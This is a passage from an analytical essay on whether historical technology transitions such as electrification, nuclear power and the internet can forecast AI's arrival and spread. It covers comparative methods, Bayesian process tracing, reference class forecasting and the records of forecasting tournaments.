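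Six more rules fit if the forecaster may join two conditions with "and" or "or". For example, one rule is that a transition is slow if suppliers need costly new plants and compete with an older product. Of the eight simple rules, four imply that AI will spread slowly and four that it will spread quickly. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, even though each rule fits every past case.

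A well-chosen sixth case, such as nuclear power in France, could help. France opened its first power reactors in the early 1960s and got more than half its electricity from nuclear power by the mid-1980s, so its transition was fast. The French utility was state-owned but still fits the description of a regulated utility. France therefore counts against the four rules that predict a slow transition for anything a regulated utility sells through costly new plants. Three of the four remaining rules imply a slow transition for AI.

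But this depends on one debatable entry in the table, which is whether France had an older product that could do the job of nuclear power. France had much less cheap coal than the United States. If that means it had no such product, the four rules still hold. If its coal and oil stations count as one, then French and American nuclear power have identical rows but opposite outcomes, and no rule based on these five conditions can fit both. A forecaster would then have to add a sixth condition, such as having a single national buyer, which doubles the number of possible combinations to 64.

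Lijphart warns against dropping a hypothesis over a single contrary case. He admits to having done this himself, when he used the stable six-party system of the Netherlands between the wars to attack a claim that so many parties make a country unstable. One stable country doesn't refute a claim that many parties usually bring instability. This is good advice, but it makes a hypothesis about five technologies very hard to test, because if one exception can't count against it, agreement in all five cases shouldn't count for much in its favor.

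### Are the conclusions too certain?

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991) that Mill's methods need four assumptions that rarely hold in social life. A cause must always produce its effect, the measurements must contain no errors, the outcome must have only one cause, and causes must not change one another's effects.

The table of technologies probably breaks all four. If competition from an older product makes a transition slow four times out of five, the chance that two such technologies are both slow is 64%, so a researcher would wrongly reject a real cause more than a third of the time. As for measurement, someone could date the internet from 1969, when the American military's research network first connected computers. Its transition would then count as slow, and all eight simple rules would fail.

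Slow transitions may have different causes, as the different delays of steam and electricity suggest. Causes may also interact. The cost of new plants seems to have delayed nuclear reactors much more than nuclear bombs, perhaps because a government at war will pay for a plant that a power company would postpone.

John Goldthorpe, another sociologist, made a related criticism in 1997. He argued that knowing a few cases in depth doesn't solve the small-number problem, because researchers still need enough cases to rule out other explanations before they can claim that one thing caused another.

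Mahoney and Terrie reply that these critics mistake the purpose of the research. A statistician wants the average effect of a cause across a large population, while a historian of the French Revolution wants to explain that event as completely as possible. A missing cause or a wrong measurement is therefore a serious fault, and other specialists will try to find it. Mahoney and Terrie also say that such scholars test explanations mainly by looking inside each case, and less by comparing which causes and outcomes are present or absent across cases.

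The sociologist Charles Ragin has a different answer in *The Comparative Method*. He lists every combination of conditions with its outcome, as in the table above, then uses logic to remove conditions that make no difference. His method allows several combinations of causes to lead to the same result, so electrification and nuclear power could each have been slow for different reasons. This deals with Lieberson's objections about single causes and interactions, but it doesn't help with chance or errors in the table, and the 27 empty combinations remain empty unless the researcher assumes their outcomes.

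### Looking for evidence inside one case

*Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) defines process tracing as the systematic study of evidence from within a single case to assess rival explanations of that case. Detectives work in much the same way. They can solve a murder without studying a thousand similar ones, because a fingerprint or a train ticket can be very hard to explain unless a particular suspect was there.

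The argument for process tracing is that one transition contains many observations. American electrification is a single case, but the record includes what factory owners said they were buying, which machines toolmakers adapted and when power became cheaper. Some of these facts would be surprising if a given explanation were false, and one such fact can be stronger evidence for the explanation than several additional cases.

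Fairfield and Charman, in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022), put this reasoning into numbers. They use Bayes' rule, which can be written for two rival explanations as:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true. If both explanations make the evidence equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

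Suppose productivity lagged during electrification either mainly because owners had to reorganise their factories or mainly because power was still expensive. Before looking at the evidence, a forecaster considers these two explanations equally likely. The facts in the following table come from the history of American factories, but the probabilities are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Chance if reorganisation was the main cause | Chance if expensive power was the main cause | Likelihood ratio |
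|---|---|---|---|
| A factory superintendent would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Manufacturers reported 20% to 30% more output from the same space, machines and workers | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Power from utilities became much cheaper shortly before productivity surged | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 6 × 2 × 1/3 = 4. The odds move from even to 4 to 1, so the forecaster is now 80% confident that reorganisation was the main cause. The superintendent's remark raises the odds the most. Many facts fit the reorganisation explanation, but few would be as surprising as this one if owners had mainly been waiting for cheaper power.

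The forecaster has to judge each ratio given the evidence already counted. The superintendent and the manufacturers were all enthusiasts for electric drive, so the manufacturers' evidence is less surprising once the forecaster knows the superintendent's. Treating the two as independent would give them too much weight. The two explanations also have to exclude each other, an issue that *Understanding Bayesianism* discusses in defending the method. If cheap power and reorganisation mattered about equally, that is a third explanation and needs its own column. David and Wright's account, in which several changes reinforced one another, is close to this.

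A sceptic might say that superintendents who liked their new motors would say such things whatever the price of power, and so lower the first ratio from 6 to 2. The final odds then fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn that nobody can specify such probabilities without ambiguity, but they think the calculation is useful for pinpointing where two scholars disagree. Here the disagreement about electrification is over how much to trust one superintendent's enthusiasm, and reading more of his letters or accounts might settle it.

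Their appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, applies the method to Fairfield's earlier study of how governments tax economic elites in very unequal democracies. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, praises their book even for researchers who would rather reason this way without writing down probabilities. The informal approach is probably best here too, since the 80% comes from invented inputs and the useful part is asking how surprising each fact would be under the rival explanation.

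Process tracing is a good answer to the charge that a researcher with five cases has only five observations. It doesn't require a cause to produce its effect every time, and it allows for unreliable evidence. But a researcher could read a thousand letters from American factory owners and become almost certain why those factories were slow, yet learn little about whether the same cause operates anywhere else.

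### Choosing cases by how they turned out

All five past technologies in the worked example succeeded to some extent, and a forecaster would have had little reason to think of them if they had failed. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how misleading it can be to choose only successful cases. Scholars had noticed that several fast-growing Asian economies kept their trade unions weak, and some concluded that repressing labour helped a poor country grow. Geddes looked at a much larger group of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and found that the relationship largely disappeared.

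It is easy to make the same mistake with technology by concluding from the atomic bomb and the internet, whose early development governments paid for, that concentrated state funding makes a transition fast. The British and French governments also paid for Concorde, and only 14 of those supersonic airliners ever entered airline service. The table includes nuclear power as a partial disappointment, but it has no failure as bad as Concorde.

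Geddes also criticised Skocpol for relying on countries that had revolutions. Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped to cause them, and Geddes found Latin American countries that lost wars without having a revolution. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, replies that these cases refute Skocpol only if she meant that foreign threats always lead to revolution. If she meant that threats make revolution more likely, the right test is to compare how often revolutions followed threats with how often they happened without them. That comparison requires cases without revolutions, so Sekhon's reply defends Skocpol's hypothesis better than it defends her choice of cases.

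Mahoney and Terrie argue that choosing cases by outcome is natural for someone who wants to explain particular outcomes. Selection bias usually arises when a researcher treats a sample as representative of a larger population. Someone who studies every case in a group and makes no claim about other cases avoids this problem. Mahoney and Terrie don't think researchers can set the scope arbitrarily, but they expect a detailed explanation to fail quickly when extended to new cases, which tend to have causes of their own, so a narrow scope is a sensible precaution. They add that selection bias does become a problem when a scholar extends a theory beyond the cases it came from, which is what a forecaster wants to do.

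### Galton's problem

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor published a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If ten neighbouring peoples had copied a custom from an eleventh, the eleven cases were closer to one independent observation than to eleven. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, and Lijphart points out that ordinary statistical controls don't solve it.

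Technologies influence one another even more directly than societies do. Electricity made computers possible, and the internet spread quickly partly because many people already had a computer and a telephone line. Civilian reactors grew out of the nuclear weapons programme. One of the first large problems that American scientists ran on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

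A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when cases are correlated. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, the cases contain as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. With five technologies and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or fewer than two cases. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

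Forecasters also need to know about these connections. If computers spread faster because electricity was already in place, AI should benefit from both, and from the internet as well. A researcher can account for this by tracing how each technology prepared the way for the next, but would miss it by treating the five transitions as separate trials. There is only one such sequence, though, so the evidence for any pattern in it comes from process tracing and not from comparing independent cases.

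### Ding's comparison of industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, uses close comparison to draw conclusions about AI in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He asks which country gains most from a new technology, so he focuses on diffusion and says little about when advanced AI will arrive or how abruptly.

In the 1980s many American officials feared that Japan would become the world's leading economy because it was ahead in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, compares this with the current AI race between the United States and China. Ding thinks both worries rely on a mistaken theory of past industrial revolutions, in which a country rises by dominating the most innovative new industries, which political scientists call leading sectors. He argues instead that the advantage goes to the country that spreads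 a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and that this usually takes decades.

Ding tests the two theories against each other on three industrial revolutions. Reviewers summarise the cases in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). On Ding's account, Britain led the first revolution because it had many mechanical engineers who could introduce machinery in one trade after another. In the second, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across its industries and pulled ahead in productivity. In the third, Japanese firms dominated several new industries, but computers spread more widely in the United States.

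The leading countries all had a good way of training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding calls this skill infrastructure. It included mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in Britain and computer science degrees in the late twentieth-century United States.

Ding's design is stronger than a list of successes in two ways. He doesn't only look at countries that rose, because he includes Japan, where the rival theory predicted a change of leader that didn't happen. In a later chapter, he also uses statistics from a wider group of countries to test the link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers, much as Lijphart advised for a second stage.

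The final chapter applies the theory to AI. China scores well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but Ding finds that it trails the United States in software engineering and in how widely its businesses use information technology. He concludes that the United States was better placed to spread AI through its economy. In the roundtable, he adds that American policy focuses too much on keeping advanced technology from leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the American supply of AI engineers.

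Many explanations can fit three revolutions. An English-speaking country led in all three, so a theory that English-speaking countries win would fit the outcomes as well as Ding's does. The evidence within each case about who trained the engineers and where they went to work makes Ding's explanation the better one.

Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States for more basic reasons. It had far fewer people, and after 1990 its leaders and voters accepted slow growth instead of painful reforms. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. If Kang is right, Japan's failure is poor evidence for Ding's theory and should not reassure Americans worried about China.

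Ding answers that he is interested in productivity as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. These two figures can't come from the same kind of measurement. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American output per person its total would have been only about 43%. The 71% figure probably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong. Ding's answer works for productivity, where Japan had come close, but Kang's objection about total size is still a good one.

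Other reviewers ask how anyone could use the theory in advance. Drezner calls it purely retrospective, since it depends on knowing which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have begun to measure early on whether a technology is general-purpose, for example by counting how many fields use its vocabulary in their patents. That might work for AI, but it wouldn't show how long the technology will take to spread.

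Wei and Solingen would like Ding to specify beforehand which training systems are effective, so that he isn't inferring it from the outcome. Ding concedes that he doesn't, and says that the form of effective training has changed each time while its function has stayed the same. This is a weakness for forecasting, because if evening lectures worked for machinery and degrees worked for computers, a government can't learn from the historical cases what would work for AI. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a different kind of technology that spreads by replacing workers and copying itself. If so, Ding's mechanism would matter much less, because it depends on human engineers.

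Seow, a historian of technology, asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides. One country could have the most AI users while another has the most hours of use, so whether Ding's prediction appears correct could depend on which measure is used.

### From explaining a past case to forecasting a new one

To explain why electrification was slow, a historian has to show that a cause present in American factories produced the delay. To forecast from that explanation, someone also has to show that the cause will be present in the new case, that it will work the same way, and that nothing will offset it. Evidence about the old case can't establish this alone, which is why Norton and Bartha both want facts about the new case too.

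Each extra step in reasoning from a past case to a forecast lowers the confidence that the case can justify. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the need to reorganise factories was the main cause of electricity's delay. If that is right, they think there is a 60% chance that firms will need an equally large reorganisation to get the main benefit of AI. The chance that both are true is then only 48%, even though they consider the explanation for electricity's delay well established. AI could still spread slowly for some other reason, as steam did, but the history of electrification would not then support the forecast.

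The second number is harder to improve, because more archival work can raise the 80% but can't show how firms use AI. One way to improve it is to test the explanation on cases that weren't used to form it. Ding did this for computers when he moved from a few great powers to a larger group of countries. David and Wright did something similar for electricity when they compared American industries with one another and then looked at Britain and Japan. If reorganisation keeps explaining delays in new cases, a forecaster has more reason to expect it to cause delays again.

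An explanation can also fail such a test. A historian who finds that late adopters of electricity avoided most of the delay can limit the explanation to countries that went first. A forecaster can also narrow an explanation, but can't use it to forecast AI if the narrower version excludes AI.

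## How accurate have forecasts from analogies and base rates been?

Forecasts of what a road or railway will cost are easy to check because governments build many of them and record what they spend. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that after adjusting for inflation, railways cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. He argues that if poor data caused the errors, cost forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve as the data get better. Because the forecasts were usually too low and hadn't improved in 70 years, he blames optimism and promoters who deliberately underestimate costs to win funding.

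His remedy, reference class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure. Planners collect comparable finished projects, work out the distribution of their cost overruns, and use it to adjust the estimate for the new project. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the British Department for Transport, using 172 finished roads and smaller classes of other projects. The table shows how much they told planners to add to their estimates.

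| Type of project | For a 50% chance of staying within budget | For an 80% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |

The first recorded use came in October 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers working for the Scottish Parliament added 57% instead and got £400 million. The city never built that line as planned. In 2014 it opened a shorter system made from parts of two proposed lines, at a cost of £776 million. Because the route was different, the final cost isn't a fair test of the reviewers' estimate, but it doesn't suggest that the estimate was too high.

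### Did the base rate make budgets more accurate?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the Treasury made such adjustments compulsory in 2003. These projects exceeded their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in a 2002 study of 50 earlier public projects. Planners had aimed for half of the projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used computer simulations instead, the target was 70%, but 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

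The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the improvement. The 2002 study covered many kinds of large public projects, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, for which Flyvbjerg's average overrun was only 20.4%. If a road would have exceeded its budget by 20.4%, raising that budget by 15% reduces the overrun to 4.7% (1.204 / 1.15 = 1.047). Park's British roads exceeded their budgets by 4.66%. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that planners were estimating about as badly as before and that the added 15% produced nearly all of the improvement.

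This is still a forecasting success because the budgets were closer to the final costs. But individual projects still missed their budgets by very wide margins. One cost 176% more than its budget and another 58% less. The base rate corrected the average error but didn't show which projects would go wrong. Park also counted only completed projects, which leaves out any that went badly enough to be cancelled.

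In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. The method added little in Iceland because road forecasts there were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that it would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A study of 52 projects faced the usual trade-off between choosing closely matched cases and having enough of them.

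Flyvbjerg says that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. For example, his figures for computing projects gave a recommended addition of between 10% and 200%, which was not based on a distribution. A planner in 2004 therefore had no precise base rate even for ordinary government software.

The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later added more projects to the transport reference class, and also covered delays and overestimated benefits. A forecaster of AGI can't expand their reference class in this way.

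### What an hour of training did

The Good Judgment Project is a harder test of base rates, because wars and elections resemble one another much less than roads do. Its team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the team studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers about more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

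The researchers gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of training on comparison classes, common biases and averaging several estimates. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate than the untrained ones on a score based on squared errors, where lower is better. The gain was useful but modest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32. Improving that score by 10% is like being 83% confident and right 83% of the time.

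The experiment tested the whole course, so it doesn't show how much the comparison classes contributed. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases. That group improved by 11%, while the group taught to use comparison classes improved by 10%.

More direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of ten principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to greater accuracy. This supports the outside view but doesn't establish that it caused the improvement, because forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and the better forecasters may have been more likely to do so.

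Most of the tournament's questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. Kokotajlo writes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. He concludes that the tournament doesn't directly show how useful reference classes are for advanced AI, though he still recommends using them far more than comes naturally.

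Kokotajlo also cited Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, as support for the outside view. The experts in it did worse than simple rules that extended the current trend. This is good evidence against trusting an expert's unaided judgment, but extending a trend is different from counting similar cases, as Kokotajlo later argued when he criticized the term "outside view".

One result suggests that forecasting is a real skill. Each year the project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that rank the following year, whereas almost none would have done so by luck alone.

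### Analogies in eight conflicts

Calculating a base rate requires a class of cases, but people more often argue from one or two analogies. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a stricter procedure makes forecasts from analogies more accurate. They gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts and asked which decision the parties would make.

Experts who answered without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others followed a fixed procedure in which they listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched each past outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers, so the experts couldn't adjust it to suit their intuition. These forecasts were right 46% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the expert had thought of at least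 two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together didn't improve accuracy.

The rise from 32% to 46% is fairly good evidence that the procedure helps, although eight conflicts is a small sample. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts weren't randomly assigned to have two analogies and relevant experience. Those who had both may have known more about that sort of dispute, and might have beaten the others without the procedure.

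The best group also had direct experience of the events they used as analogies, which AI forecasters lack. A labour negotiator can remember how several strikes ended. Nobody working today took part in the electrification of American factories, and the people who compare it with AI know it from the same few historians. AI forecasters also have no agreed list of possible outcomes to choose from. Even under the experiment's better conditions, four in ten forecasts were wrong.

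### The railway as a guide to space travel

In the early 1960s NASA funded a study by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on how space exploration might change American society. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the resulting book, *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), in which historians and economists examined how railways had changed American business, politics and imagination, and considered what this history suggested about rockets. It is an unusually careful attempt to predict a technology's effects from one historical case.

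The economist Robert Fogel contributed the most sceptical chapter. He had calculated that if the United States had moved its goods by canal, river and wagon instead of by rail in 1890, the extra cost would have been less than 5% of national income. If even the railway had not been indispensable to growth, he saw little reason to expect the space programme to be.

His caution looks right so far. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4% in 1966 and fell to around 1% within a decade. Space has had no equivalent of a railway boom, with private firms carrying large numbers of people and goods to new places. The largest economic benefits have come from satellites used for communications, weather monitoring and navigation. In that respect, the telegraph would have been a better analogue than the railway, because these satellites carry information rather than people or goods.

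But Fogel's success is weak support for forecasting by analogy. Much of his argument was that people had misunderstood the railway itself, and his warning that a single invention rarely transforms an economy would have been safe to make about most technologies of the 1960s. The book also gave few dates and no probabilities, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It was more useful as a list of questions, such as which existing industries would supply the new one and how the government's role would change.

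### Forecasts twenty or thirty years ahead

Luke Muehlhauser searched for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that somebody had later checked, and reported the results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found few good ones, and concluded that the evidence didn't show how accurate people can be over such periods. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to judge or had no probabilities attached. It was also hard to tell how difficult they had been, and a high hit rate means little if the forecasts were easy.

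The military researchers Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favorable result in 2018. They asked experts to assess 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, and judged the overall accuracy quite high. They also found a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about physical effects.

Richard Albright had found a similar divide in 2002, when he reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by the end of the century in 1967. A panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident outside computers and communications.

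These hit rates depend on how generous the judges are. The first item on the 1967 list was that lasers would have multiple applications, which almost any later use would confirm. A forecast that half of households would own a laser by 1990 would have been much easier to score, but also much more likely to be wrong. A forecaster can therefore get a better record by making vague predictions than by making useful ones.

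The record of computing forecasts is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI, but it probably owes a lot to decades of steady improvement in computer chips, which made trends easy to extend. It doesn't show that anyone can use the history of other technologies to predict when AGI will arrive. Well-informed people also extended a trend to make the official forecasts of nuclear power, which were ten times too high.

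### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, all superforecasters or experts in the relevant fields, and the 38 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

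| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts', so the experts' forecasts would fit the results about 65 times better. But Galton's problem applies here too, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have produced all four surprises.

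Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

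Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these simple methods because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed completely on the AI tests, where new systems kept setting records.

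In 2026 the institute reported on a newer panel of experts and concluded that the median expert was probably still underestimating AI progress. Most of the panel's forecasts haven't come due, so this conclusion is weaker evidence than the scores from the 2022 tournament.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. In early 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measured progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development forecast to take two years would take three. They deserve credit for making testable predictions and reporting the result, but they graded their own work and had only one year of predictions to check.

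*AI 2027* and the 2022 tournament show that forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress. The two used different measures over different years, so their results don't imply that the truth lies halfway between them. *AI 2027* relied mostly on extending AI's own trends and working out how automated research would speed up progress, and this inside view predicted faster progress than occurred in the forecast's first year.

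### Did base rates cause the misses?

The superforecasters underestimated AI, perhaps because they trusted base rates. They had excelled at questions where little changes within a year, and they may have carried the habit of expecting little change over to AI. The green technology results partly fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon removal but less accurate on AI.

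The same results also suggest that the superforecasters weren't simply applying a general rule that new technologies disappoint. That rule would have led them to expect little from green hydrogen, but they expected far too much. Their lower forecasts for AI could also have come from knowing less about language models than the experts did, or from distrusting AI companies' claims.

The institute's summary gives probabilities and scores but doesn't analyse the reasons behind them, so it can't settle the question. An analysis would have to compare what accurate and inaccurate forecasters wrote at the time about the same question, and record which base rate each person used, because different base rates implied different forecasts. For example, when researchers released the MATH test in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems, and by mid-2022 a Google model had solved 50%. A forecaster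 who looked at how quickly AI had mastered earlier tests would have expected very high scores by 2025, while one who looked at how often any measure improves that fast would have expected a slowdown.

The results so far also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants who did well on the short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risks up to 2100 as those who did badly, with all correlations close to zero. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and experts gave it 9%.

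## Is AI different in a way that cancels the precedents?

Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI, possibly because they assumed it would behave like other technologies. People who think AI is different usually say that it spreads faster than earlier technologies, fits into existing work without much reorganisation, and can speed up its own development. Even if these claims are true, history could still be a useful guide, because a difference cancels a precedent only if it removes the cause of what happened last time.

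### Who sets the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. Narayanan uses language models to illustrate the four stages of this change. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Next, individuals start using the products. Finally, organisations change their procedures and legislatures sometimes change the law. Faster research shortens only the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades even if research speeds up greatly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that, on this view, research also depends on what people learn from using AI outside the laboratory.

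Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from software that predicts what people will do, such as commit another crime. They looked at about 50 uses of it and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is caution about tools that may fail in use. A sepsis prediction tool that had done well in its maker's own tests missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals that bought it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the software, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

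The AI Futures Project replied later in 2025 that sepsis tools are a poor guide to how fast people will adopt AI. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff before anyone could use one. A doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anybody, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that the boldest users will set the pace regardless of what the most careful ones do. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. It argues that AI companies, which face little regulation and already know how to use AI, could use it to build far better AI before most hospitals had changed their procedures.

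Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently asked different questions, so both may be accurate. Together they suggest that doctors took up AI quickly and without permission, mostly for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

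The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took more than twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor blame safety, which limited developers to testing on real roads in small steps. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that the cars' software learned too little from each mile, which better AI could fix. That is a good reason not to treat twenty years as fixed. But however quickly a new kind of driver learns, a regulator can't measure how often it kills someone until it has driven enough miles.

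### What both sides accept

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. This is a higher standard than Davidson's definition of AGI. Until strong AGI is built, they expect that automating one part of a job will leave another part as the bottleneck, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems.

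They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think this unlikely, because they expect building it to require long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Three members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027* earlier that year.

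Both sides therefore accept electrification as a reasonable precedent for the AI of 2025, but they disagree about how long that kind of AI will last. The claim that AI is different is partly about machines that don't exist yet, so data on present systems can't fully settle it, though they do bear on each of the three supposed differences.

### Does AI spread faster?

The best-known evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a social network is of little use to people until their friends join, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. Netflix charged a subscription and started with a limited range of films. They add that about a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users, which would mean its growth slowed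 soon after the period the chart covers.

They also object that deployment only makes a capability available, while diffusion requires people to use it. OpenAI can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after it released models that reason before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, reported survey results showing that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. In the previous week, 27% of workers had used it for their jobs, but only 10% had done so every workday. A year later, the same economists put the share of adults using it at 54.6% in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. That was far above the adoption rate of personal computers three years after their launch, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity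 is finally hitting the real economy*. Most of the year's growth came outside work, where use rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, while use at work rose from 33.3% to 37.4%.

The same survey now also covers working hours, the measure that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures, which are workers' own estimates. The three series may start on slightly different dates.

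| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

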